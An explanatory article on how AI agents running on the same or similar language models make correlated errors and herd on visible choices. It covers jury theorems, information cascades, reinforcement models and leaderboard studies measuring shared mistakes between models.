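# Correlated Judgment and Herding Among AI Agents Built on the Same Model

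## What it means for many agents to share a model

An AI agent is a language model that software has given a role, instructions and some means of acting, such as searching the web, sending a message or casting a vote. Companies and researchers often run agents in groups, and many agents in a group, or in a whole market, run on the same few models. Their judgments can then go wrong together. Sometimes the agents make the same mistake separately because they run on the same model or similar ones. At other times they see what other agents have chosen and change their own choices to match, which is called herding.

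### Base models, agents and personas

A developer makes a language model by training a large neural network on text until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. An agent's base model is the trained language model it runs on. Some researchers use the term only for a model that has not yet been trained as an assistant, but the wider sense is more useful for discussing agents. One set of weights can serve thousands of agents at once, since each agent is a separate stream of text processed using those weights.

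The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a literature review. A lead agent splits the question into parts and assigns each to a subagent, and the subagents work in parallel. All of the agents can run on the same base model, and only their instructions make one of them the leader. When an agent needs a tool, the model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text.

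Agents of this sort now account for much of the use of language models. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the annual study of a service that passes requests on to models from dozens of developers, accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. (The label describes behaviour. A person may be supervising such an account closely.)

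A persona is a description of a character in an agent's instructions, such as a retired accountant who dislikes jargon. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) used personas in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* when they asked models to review books as if they were one of ten named people. A persona changes the text the model reads but not its weights, so agents that all run on one base model are a single-model population, whatever their personas. Researchers have to test how far a persona changes an agent's judgment and not just its tone.

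### Why two runs of one model can differ

A model gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose an agent is choosing a rating and the only two possible tokens are "7", with a score of 2, and "6", with a score of 1. At T = 1 the agent writes 7 about 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. At T = 0 the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

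So two runs can differ simply because the draws came out differently. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that they can also differ at temperature zero. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, traces this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of the additions varies with batch size. If two tokens nearly tie, this can change which one the agent picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

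Two runs of the same model are not independent judges, because they are draws from the same distribution and share its bias. If a model's ratings of a document centre on 7 where a careful expert would give 5, a hundred runs will scatter around 7, and their average will still be about 2 points too high.

### Votes, rankings and recommendations

Voting is the simplest way to turn many judgments into one outcome. For example, five agents each decide whether a forum comment breaks the rules, and the forum deletes it if at least three say it does. In a ranking, an agent puts items in order and someone works down the list, as when an agent sorts two hundred job applications and the employer interviews the top ten. Recommendations produce a joint outcome without anyone combining them. If thousands of people ask their shopping assistants for a good kettle and each assistant names one, the joint outcome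 is the week's sales chart.

The same flaw in a model does different damage in votes, rankings and recommendations. In a vote, it matters only if it changes the majority decision. In rankings, an applicant whom the model underrates ranks lower with every employer that uses it. With recommendations, the assistants may also be able to see the sales chart, in which case a product's early lead can influence what later assistants recommend.

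### Shared error and herding

Suppose a hundred agents each rate the same consultant's report from 1 to 10. The report reads well, but a table on page 30 contains an arithmetic mistake that invalidates the conclusion. A careful reader would give the report a 4, but the agents' average is 8.

Shared error is one explanation. Each agent worked alone and saw nothing of the others, but they all run on a model that gives weight to fluent prose and tends to miss errors in tables, so nearly all of them arrived at 8.

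Herding could produce the same average if the agents rate in turn and each sees the earlier ratings. For example, the first agent happens to give a 9. The second would have given a 5 on its own, but it sees the 9 and gives a 7. After a dozen agents, the displayed average is a stable 8. Herding is called a cascade when, as here, each copied choice strengthens the signal that later agents see.

It is hard to tell from the final hundred ratings alone whether the agents herded or shared an error, and the remedies are different. Hiding the ratings until every agent has finished stops herding but not shared error, which occurs even when agents can't see one another's ratings. Moving half of the agents to another model may reduce shared error, if the other model catches mistakes in tables, but agents on different models can still copy one another. Rerunning the exercise from the start can help distinguish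 the two. Shared error will produce roughly the same 8, whereas a cascade depends on the first ratings, so if the first agent had drawn a 3, the group might have settled near 3.

To separate shared error from herding, researchers need an independent baseline, which is how the same agents rate when they can't see each other's choices. Researchers can then identify shared error from the mistakes the agents have in common in the baseline, and herding from any shift toward earlier ratings once the agents can see them.

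Correlated judgment and herding can occur together. In a single-model population, the early ratings come from the same skewed distribution as the rest, so a cascade is more likely to start in the direction of the shared error than against it. The agents probably also share a readiness to follow earlier ratings, since that comes from the base model too.

Guidance on multi-agent systems treats correlated judgment and herding as separate risks. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists "monoculture collapse" and "conformity bias" as separate failures in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists feedback loops between agents and correlation through shared components as separate things to check for.

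Another case fits neither description neatly. If the hundred raters are told that they will earn a bonus for giving the most common rating, they have a reason to pick an obvious number even without seeing anyone else's. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses "strategic" for similarity that agents adjust in response to incentives, and "primary" for the similarity they show anyway. Hiding the ratings would not remove either kind.

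### How much two agents can share

Agents that run on copies of one model share the most. Their weights are identical, so any difference between the agents comes from their instructions, the material they read, or chance. A fine-tuned version of a model is closely related to the original because it starts from the same weights, which further training on extra data then changes to some degree.

Different models from one developer share less. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, has 66 models in a range of sizes. Such models have different weights, but a developer is likely to reuse much of its data and many of its training methods from one to the next.

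Models from competing developers learn from overlapping text, with similar techniques. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a system can therefore be a monoculture even when its agents run on different companies' models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) likewise lists both a single shared model and models trained on the same data as possible sources of common outcomes. Shared tools can add to the overlap. For example, two agents on unrelated models that use the same search engine may both read the same inaccurate page.

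Product names are a poor guide to which agents share a model. Two competing hiring tools may send their applications to the same model, in which case the same model assesses an applicant who tries both.

### Monoculture, from farming to AI

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Computer security researchers adopted the comparison, and it later spread to lending and hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and models mathematically how this can cause harm even without an outside shock. Language model researchers also use the term for reliance on different models that behave alike. The "generative monoculture" of Wu and colleagues is a separate concept. It describes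 a single model whose output varies less than the human writing it learned from. For example, the model may write only positive reviews of a book that divided its readers.

Raghavan has since become more cautious about the comparison. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) rightly warn against concluding from a quick analogy with agriculture that algorithmic monoculture is bad. A shared model may be right, in which case agreement is desirable. Consistency can also be valuable in itself, such as when two similar applicants should get similar treatment. But the analogy also understates a risk, because a farmer can see that a crop has died, while a hundred agents that agree on an 8 look like a success. As the Gradient Institute observes, an operator may have no way to tell a joint failure from well-founded agreement.

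In finance, most firms use models from a few providers. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, found that 76% of the financial firms they surveyed use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These shares total 168%, so many firms use more than one provider. The figures don't show how many firms share a model, because two OpenAI customers may be running different ones.

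Qwen is by far the most widely adapted family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of these models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Qwen was the starting point for 69% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. These percentages are based on uploads, and an uploaded model may never be used in a working agent.

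No single figure covers the whole market for AI models. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines revenue, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and argues that the available data are neither complete nor comparable. In OpenRouter's own data, for example, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, while closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Heavy use of one model creates the conditions for joint error, but as of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

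### What different studies can establish

Mathematical theory shows what follows if the hundred ratings are correlated to a given degree, or if agents follow a display with a given strength, but both numbers have to be measured. To measure the correlation, researchers put the same questions to many models separately and count how often they miss the same ones. No model sees another's answer, so herding cannot affect the count. Most models get hard questions wrong whether or not they share anything, which makes it difficult to decide how much agreement is too much. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any finding of too much agreement depends on the null model (the assumption about how often independent models would agree) and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

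Researchers can measure herding directly in a controlled experiment by showing earlier choices to some agents, hiding them from others, and comparing the two groups. If nothing else differs between the groups, seeing the earlier choices caused any gap in their behavior. Such an experiment cannot show whether agents would behave the same way outside it, with longer instructions and other things to read. Data from platforms where agents post and vote come closer to real conditions, but a post there may be popular because it is good rather than because agents followed earlier votes, and nobody can rerun the platform with the votes hidden.

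Simulations are useful when each round of choices changes what the agents see next. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) criticizes research on monoculture for mostly examining one-off decisions. In a financial market, by contrast, the agents' trades move the price that all of them read before trading again, so an error can grow. A simulation can follow that loop for any number of rounds, though its results depend on the market rules the researcher wrote. Tests of remedies change one feature of a group, such as its mix of models or what its members can see, and check whether its decisions improve. They can show that a change helps on the tasks tested, even when they don't show how much of the original problem was shared error and how much was herding.

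## Theory: shared errors in a vote and feedback from visible choices

The case for asking several agents instead of one goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. In it, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right gives no hint about whether another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group (always odd in size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

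If nine voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least five of them are. The probability of that is the sum of C(9, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(9−j) for j from 5 to 9, or about 90%, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of nine. With three such voters the probability is 78%, and with twenty-five it is 98%. The majority is right more often than a single voter because the voters make their mistakes on different questions, so the others can usually outvote those who are wrong.

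The theorem also implies that majority voting reduces accuracy when independent voters are each right less than half the time. If nine such voters are each right 30% of the time, their majority is right about 10% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it does not make their votes statistically independent, because the votes can have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. If a witness lies convincingly, many of them will be wrong together. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) argues that Condorcet's assumption requires the truth itself to be the most recent common cause of the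 votes. In a courtroom, that cause is usually a shared body of evidence, which may be misleading. Agents built on the same base model also have its weights as a common cause, even when they read different evidence.

### How correlation limits a majority

The simplest way to add correlation to the example is to have a single draw determine all nine votes with probability c, and otherwise have the voters choose independently. Each voter is still right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two voters' errors is c.

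Let c be 0.39, close to the average that Kohli (2026) measured for a panel of nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. When the voters act as one, they are right 70% of the time. When they vote independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 0.90, or about 82%. Adding voters raises only the 90% figure. Even if it reached 100%, the majority would be right with probability 0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 1.00, or about 88%, which is the upper limit for any number of voters.

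Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions survive correlated votes if the average correlation stays below a limit. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, notes that this limit becomes stricter as the group grows. For very large groups, Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still finds the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population increases. A human electorate might meet that condition if new voters bring new sources of information. Extra runs of one model do not meet it, because each new run is as closely correlated with the earlier runs as they are with one another.

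Researchers can't work out how often a majority is right from the voters' accuracies and pairwise correlations alone. Nine voters can be right or wrong in 512 patterns, but by Kaniovski's count, the accuracies and correlations give only 46 equations for the probabilities of those patterns. Kaniovski proves two theorems that supply the missing information in different ways. In one, positive correlation makes a competent jury less accurate, and in the other it has no effect on accuracy.

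In a second example, 70% of questions are easy and 30% are deceptive. Each voter is right 88.7% of the time on easy questions and 26.3% of the time on deceptive ones, and the voters are independent within each type of question. Average accuracy is again 70% and the correlation is again 0.39, but the majority of nine is now right only 72% of the time, compared with 82% when the voters occasionally acted as one. Five voters do slightly better than nine. A very large group is right only 70% of the time, because it gets every easy question right and every deceptive question wrong.

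### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise correlation as an effective number of votes, using a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If k errors each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k when they are uncorrelated and σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k when they are correlated. The effective number of votes is the number of uncorrelated errors whose average would have the same variance as the average of the k correlated errors.

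With ρ = 0.39, nine voters are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 2.5. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here. The group is worth its full size at ρ = 0 and only one vote at ρ = 1. If ρ is negative, meaning voters tend to err on different questions, the group is worth more than its size. Large groups can't have a strongly negative average correlation, though, because two voters who each tend to err when a third is right will tend to err together.

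The formula describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority is right. The voters who sometimes act as one and the voters who face deceptive questions both have an n_eff of 2.2, but their majorities are right 82% and 72% of the time, respectively.

n_eff can also miss a shared bias, such as ratings that are all 2 points too high. A correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together from one document to the next, so a constant error doesn't affect it. If a hundred agents share that bias and their other errors are independent, ρ is zero and n_eff is a hundred.

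### Asking one model many times

A common way to get more votes is to run the same model repeatedly. Whether this helps depends on how the model's errors are spread across questions.

Two hypothetical models each score 70% on a test with two options per question. Model A has a 70% chance of being right on every question. Model B is always right on the same 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. If each model answers every question 101 times and the majority answer is taken, Model A's score rises to almost 100%, because its errors are independent and rarely form a majority. Model B's score stays at 70%, and its votes are unanimous even on the questions it gets wrong.

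Most real models probably fall somewhere in between. If a model's probability of answering a question correctly is above one half, adding runs makes the majority more likely to be right, and if it is below one half, less likely. A large vote therefore selects the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, for example if 40% of runs give it and the other 60% split evenly among three wrong answers.

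When the answer is a single token, a vote uses many runs to find the most common answer, which one run at temperature zero will usually give. Repeated runs are more useful when a model works through many steps before answering. One run may make an arithmetic mistake and another may misread a date. A vote can remove both errors, but not a misunderstanding that affects most of the runs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the jury theorem that makes this limit precise. In this version, the voters' accuracy depends on the common causes of their votes, which are grouped as "the facts". As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the facts make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that they make the two equally likely. When the voters are runs of one model, the facts include the model's weights, and the limit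 is the share of questions on which a run is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which the two are equally likely.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude from this approach that large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. This result also assumes that the voters' accuracy exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. The deceptive questions in the earlier example break this assumption, which is why five voters could do better than nine.

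A single test score cannot distinguish model A from model B. Testers have to ask each question repeatedly and look at how the answers split. A split of 98 to 2 only measures how strongly the model favors one answer, so testers need a separate source for the correct answer.

### How a herd forms

None of the voters so far has seen anyone else's choice. Two papers from 1992 showed that visible choices can mislead even perfectly rational agents. One was by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and the other was *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. The version of the argument below follows *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021).

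Agents choose in turn between two kettles, A and B, one of which is better. Before any evidence, each is equally likely to be the better one. Every agent has a private signal, such as its own reading of some reviews, which points to the better kettle 70% of the time. The signals are independent given which kettle is better. Each agent sees all the earlier agents' choices but not their signals. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

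The first agent has only its own signal, so it follows it. Suppose it chooses A. The second agent can infer that the first had a signal for A. If its own signal also favours A, it chooses A. If its signal favours B, the evidence is balanced, so it chooses B. Later agents can therefore infer the second agent's signal from its choice.

If the first two agents both chose A, the third knows of two signals for A. Even if its own signal favours B, A is ahead by two to one, so the third agent chooses A. Its choice therefore contains no information about its signal. The fourth agent and all later agents are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade, a situation in which an agent's best choice does not depend on its own signal.

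If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. Copying therefore starts once one option leads by two. Two successive agents both get the right signal with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both get the wrong one with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Since any disagreement restarts the process, the herd is right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, and wrong 15.5% of the time. On average, only about 3.4 agents use their own signals before everyone starts copying.

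The rule for ties substantially changes how often a herd is wrong. In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin. Two choices of A in a row are then weaker evidence for A, since the second agent might have had a signal for B and chosen A by coin toss. With the same 70% signals, that paper's formula gives a wrong herd 24.7% of the time.

If each of a thousand agents could see all the earlier signals, later agents would almost certainly choose the better kettle. When they see only earlier choices, evidence stops accumulating once one kettle leads by two choices, so the outcome depends heavily on the order of the signals. Signals in the order A, A, B, B produce a herd on A, while the same signals in the order B, B, A, A produce a herd on B.

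The herd is also fragile. Even if a thousand agents have chosen A, their choices contain only two signals' worth of evidence. Suppose a public test, as accurate as one private signal, then favours B. A's lead falls from two signals to one, and the next agent whose private signal favours B will choose B.

Giving agents more answers to choose from can help. If each agent can report any probability between 0 and 100% and does best by reporting what it believes, every report reveals a signal and the group eventually learns the truth. But adding only a few options may be worse than adding none. In an earlier version of the review, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider agents who must estimate a value that is either 0 or 1 and receive a penalty equal to the squared error. An agent with a 70% signal for 1 expects a penalty of 0.3 if it answers 1. If agents may also answer one half, that answer brings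 a penalty of only 0.25. The first agent therefore answers one half whatever its signal, which reveals nothing to the later agents, so they all do the same.

Banerjee's model covers a case closer to a market with many products. Agents choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which has any value. Some agents have no signal. The others have a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they can't tell which. An agent that sees an earlier choice knows that option might be exactly right, whereas a nearby option picked at random would almost certainly be worthless. An early choice can therefore attract followers even when it is wrong.

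These agents are all rational and know that members of a herd are copying. Agents that took a popularity count at face value would instead treat each copied choice as new evidence. Suppose kettle A is ahead by ten. Ten independent signals would put the odds in its favour at (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If only the first two choices reflected private signals, the odds are about 5.4 to 1. An agent that counts copied choices as evidence becomes more confident as the herd grows, and a single public test will no longer change its choice.

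### Popularity that feeds on itself

An early lead can also grow without any reasoning about evidence. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, note that an early lead can make an option more visible as well as more credible, and so attract further choices. The Pólya urn is a simple model of this kind of growth.

The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After 98 draws there are 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. If the draws continue, the share of red balls settles, but it can settle at any level. One urn may end up 80% red and another 15% red, even though both started the same way.

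Early draws have the most influence. The first changes the share of red from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In Berg's 1993 model of jury voting, which Kaniovski describes, a juror's accuracy similarly depends on all the earlier votes, and the jury can get stuck on the wrong verdict.

The balls in the urn at the start can represent the agents' preferences before they see which options are popular. If there are 7 red and 3 blue balls, red ends up in the minority about 9% of the time. If there are 70 red and 30 blue, this almost never happens. The initial preference is 70% in both cases, but it takes many more draws to outweigh a hundred balls than ten.

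In the Pólya urn, reinforcement is proportional, so a colour's chance of gaining the next ball equals its current share. If the chance is instead proportional to the colour's number of balls raised to a power γ, reinforcement is weaker when γ < 1 and stronger when γ > 1. With 60 red and 40 blue balls, the next ball is red with probability 60% if γ = 1, 55% if γ = 0.5 and 69% if γ = 2.

Over many draws, these small differences lead to very different outcomes. If γ is below 1, a lead tends to shrink, and two equally attractive colours end up with half the balls each. If γ is above 1, one colour eventually gains every new ball, and luck in the early draws decides which. In the Pólya urn, γ is exactly 1. For language-model agents, researchers can fit a related number called the majority force, β, which measures how strongly an agent's choice follows the majority it is shown.

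Weak reinforcement still increases the lead of a more attractive option. Suppose that agents choose red 70% of the time when they can't see its popularity. Once they can, each colour's chance of being chosen is proportional to its original attractiveness multiplied by its number of balls to the power γ = 0.5. Red's share then settles at 84.5% in every run, regardless of early luck. With γ = 1, red's share would gradually approach 100%. With γ above 1, blue could win if it had enough early luck.

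An urn with two colours doesn't account for the new posts, products and agents that appear on real platforms all the time. In 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published a model of growing networks that includes such newcomers. New nodes join one at a time, and each links to one or more existing nodes. The probability that it chooses a particular node is proportional to the number of links that node already has, a rule they called preferential attachment.

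The result is a network with many barely connected nodes and a few very large hubs. The share of nodes with k links falls roughly as 1/k³, so nodes with 20 links are about an eighth as common as nodes with 10. In a large network where each newcomer makes one link, two-thirds of the nodes have only one link, 1.8% have at least ten, and about one in 5,000 has at least a hundred. If newcomers ignored popularity and chose at random, only 0.2% of nodes would have ten or more links, and practically none would have a hundred.

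Older nodes have a large advantage in this model because a node's expected number of links grows with the square root of the network's size. By the time the network has 10,000 nodes, the hundredth to arrive has about ten times as many links as the newest. The hubs are smaller if reinforcement is weaker than proportional, while stronger reinforcement can leave one node linked to nearly all the others.

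Hubs don't prove that newcomers followed popularity, since better posts may also attract more links. A post's age can help separate the two explanations. If popularity alone drives growth, the largest hubs should mostly be old, so a newer post that overtakes them probably has some other advantage.

### When the private signals come from one model

The cascade model assumes that the private signals are independent. If the signals come from agents built on one base model, the same visible choices provide less evidence.

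After the first two agents choose kettle A, the third can infer that A is better with 84.5% probability if their signals are independent and each 70% accurate. That probability falls to 77% if the signals' errors have a correlation of 0.39, and to 70% if the second agent's signal duplicates the first, because the second choice then adds no information.

In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that neither voting nor debate can produce more information about the answer than the agents' pooled private information contains. Agents with the same training data have overlapping private information, so they have less to pool. Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the agents' probabilities together, which is exact only if the agents' information is independent given the correct answer. They acknowledge that this method becomes overconfident as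 the overlap increases.

The table extends the two earlier examples of correlated voters to visible choices. It gives the probability of a correct result when agents vote without seeing each other's choices, and when they choose in turn and copy the leading option once it is ahead by two. Each agent is right 70% of the time on its own.

| How the agents' errors are related | Nine hidden votes | Very many hidden votes | Herd after visible choices |
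| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 90.1% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Agents act as one 39% of the time | 82.3% | 88.3% | 78.8% |
| Easy and deceptive questions | 71.7% | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| Agents always give the same answer | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Hiding the choices of nine independent agents raises accuracy by more than five percentage points. The benefit falls to about three and a half points when the agents sometimes act as one, and it disappears in the last two rows. Hiding choices protects the agents' independent information, so it cannot help much if they have very little. These figures assume that agents wait for a lead of two before they copy. If every agent copied the first one, the herd would be right 70% of the time even with independent signals.

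A shared leaning can affect a group much like a public announcement. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if all the agents first see a public signal slightly more accurate than their private ones, they will all follow it, and their private signals won't affect the group's decision. When agents share a model, the model's leaning is already part of every private signal. Later agents may then count that leaning again each time they see another agent's choice.

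This also makes herding harder to detect by rerunning a group from the start, because the result may hardly vary between runs. On a deceptive question, where each agent's signal is wrong 73.7% of the time, a wrong herd forms in nearly nine runs out of ten. An observer who saw only the final results could easily conclude that the agents shared an error and were not copying each other. The independent baseline would reveal both the shared error and the copying, since about 74% of agents would choose the wrong option on their own, while nearly all of them would in a typical run with visible choices.

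## Measurements: how often models make the same mistakes when they answer separately

Public leaderboards often publish each model's answer to each question, so researchers can compare many models' mistakes cheaply.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

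Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On HELM, models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, random picking would give 12.7% agreement, and the average was 42.3%. All the pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than they would have at random.

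Some pairs of models gave nearly identical answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They also had 20 models rate from 1 to 10 how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand. A model's error was its rating minus the human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. That probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because a mistake in the human rating becomes part of every model's error. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', two models whose mistakes were unrelated would still show a correlation of 0.5.

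Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement on wrong answers, with the other features held constant. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last row sums their coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
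| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, how often models make the same mistakes depends far more on their accuracy than on their developer. Picking the best model from each of several companies to get independent opinions may therefore yield models that agree unusually often when they are wrong.

### Correcting for accuracy

Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong leaves out the questions that only one got wrong, which are the ones where a second opinion helps. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that uses every question, intended for studying how models judge and train one another.

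An existing measure called error consistency compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with the rate expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, compared with 50% if each is 50% accurate. Error consistency is the observed match rate minus the expected rate, divided by one minus the expected rate. An observed match rate of 82% therefore gives a score of 0 for two models that are 90% accurate and 0.64 for two that are 50% accurate.

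Goel and colleagues made two changes and called the result chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Two different wrong answers now count as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probabilities a model gives all the options, not just its final choice. A model split 51 to 49 between two options is nearly the same as one split 49 to 51, even though they choose differently.

For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. This is the sum, over all options, of one model's probability times the other's. CAPA averages it over all questions to get c_obs. The agreement expected by chance is

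c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The formula assumes that an unrelated model would spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A score of zero means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

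Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, so the link between accuracy and shared error also appears in a measure designed to correct for accuracy.

### Hard questions can look like shared error

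The chance rates in both studies rest on the assumption that questions with the same number of options are interchangeable and that their wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Jo challenges this assumption in a paper whose co-authors include Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the study of the two leaderboards.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with two options each. Each model has a 90% chance of getting each of the 60 easy questions right and a 40% chance for each of the 40 hard ones, so it scores 70% on average. Within each type of question, the two models' answers are independent.

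| Result | 60 easy questions | 40 hard questions | Total | Expected from 70% accuracy alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 48.6 | 6.4 | 55 | 49 |
| One right, one wrong | 10.8 | 19.2 | 30 | 42 |
| Both wrong | 0.6 | 14.4 | 15 | 9 |

The models fail together on 15 questions, compared with the 9 expected from their accuracy alone. The correlation between their errors and the CAPA calculated from their final answers are both 0.29, even though the models have only one thing in common, which is that the same questions are hard for them.

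A tempting wrong option also makes models' wrong answers agree more often. If one wrong option attracts 76% of mistakes and the other two attract 12% each, two unrelated models would agree on 61% of the questions they both got wrong, which is about the rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

To allow for differences between questions, Jo uses item response theory, a method that testing experts developed for exams taken by people. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question two numbers. One, d, describes how easy the question is, and the other, a, describes how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

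P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0), for example, is 50%. Once these numbers are fixed, the theory treats the test-takers' answers as independent. It can therefore serve as a null model that allows for difficulty.

Jo first estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from all the models' answers. Jo then computes a residual for each answer by subtracting the predicted probability of a correct answer from the actual result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The last step is to calculate the correlation between the residuals of each pair of models. A positive correlation means the pair agrees more than ability and difficulty can explain. To allow for tempting wrong options, Jo also treats every answer option as a separate item, which turns HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items.

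Given the true probabilities, this procedure would find no excess agreement in the 100-question example. Jo ran it on the real leaderboards once with all items equally difficult and once with difficulty allowed to vary. The equal-difficulty version found slightly more excess agreement than the two earlier measures. Allowing difficulty to vary reduced the excess substantially, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

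Goel and colleagues had also looked at difficulty and concluded that it was not an important confounder. They were testing whether it explained the rise in similarity among more accurate models, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo asks how much of the overall agreement difficulty can explain, so both could be right.

The questions themselves could still explain the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared error. Accurate models mostly miss the hardest questions. If these tend to have one tempting wrong option, or a mistake in the answer key, accurate models will often give the same answer and be marked wrong, even if they are unrelated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in difficulty and treats all wrong answers alike, including those that are nearly right.

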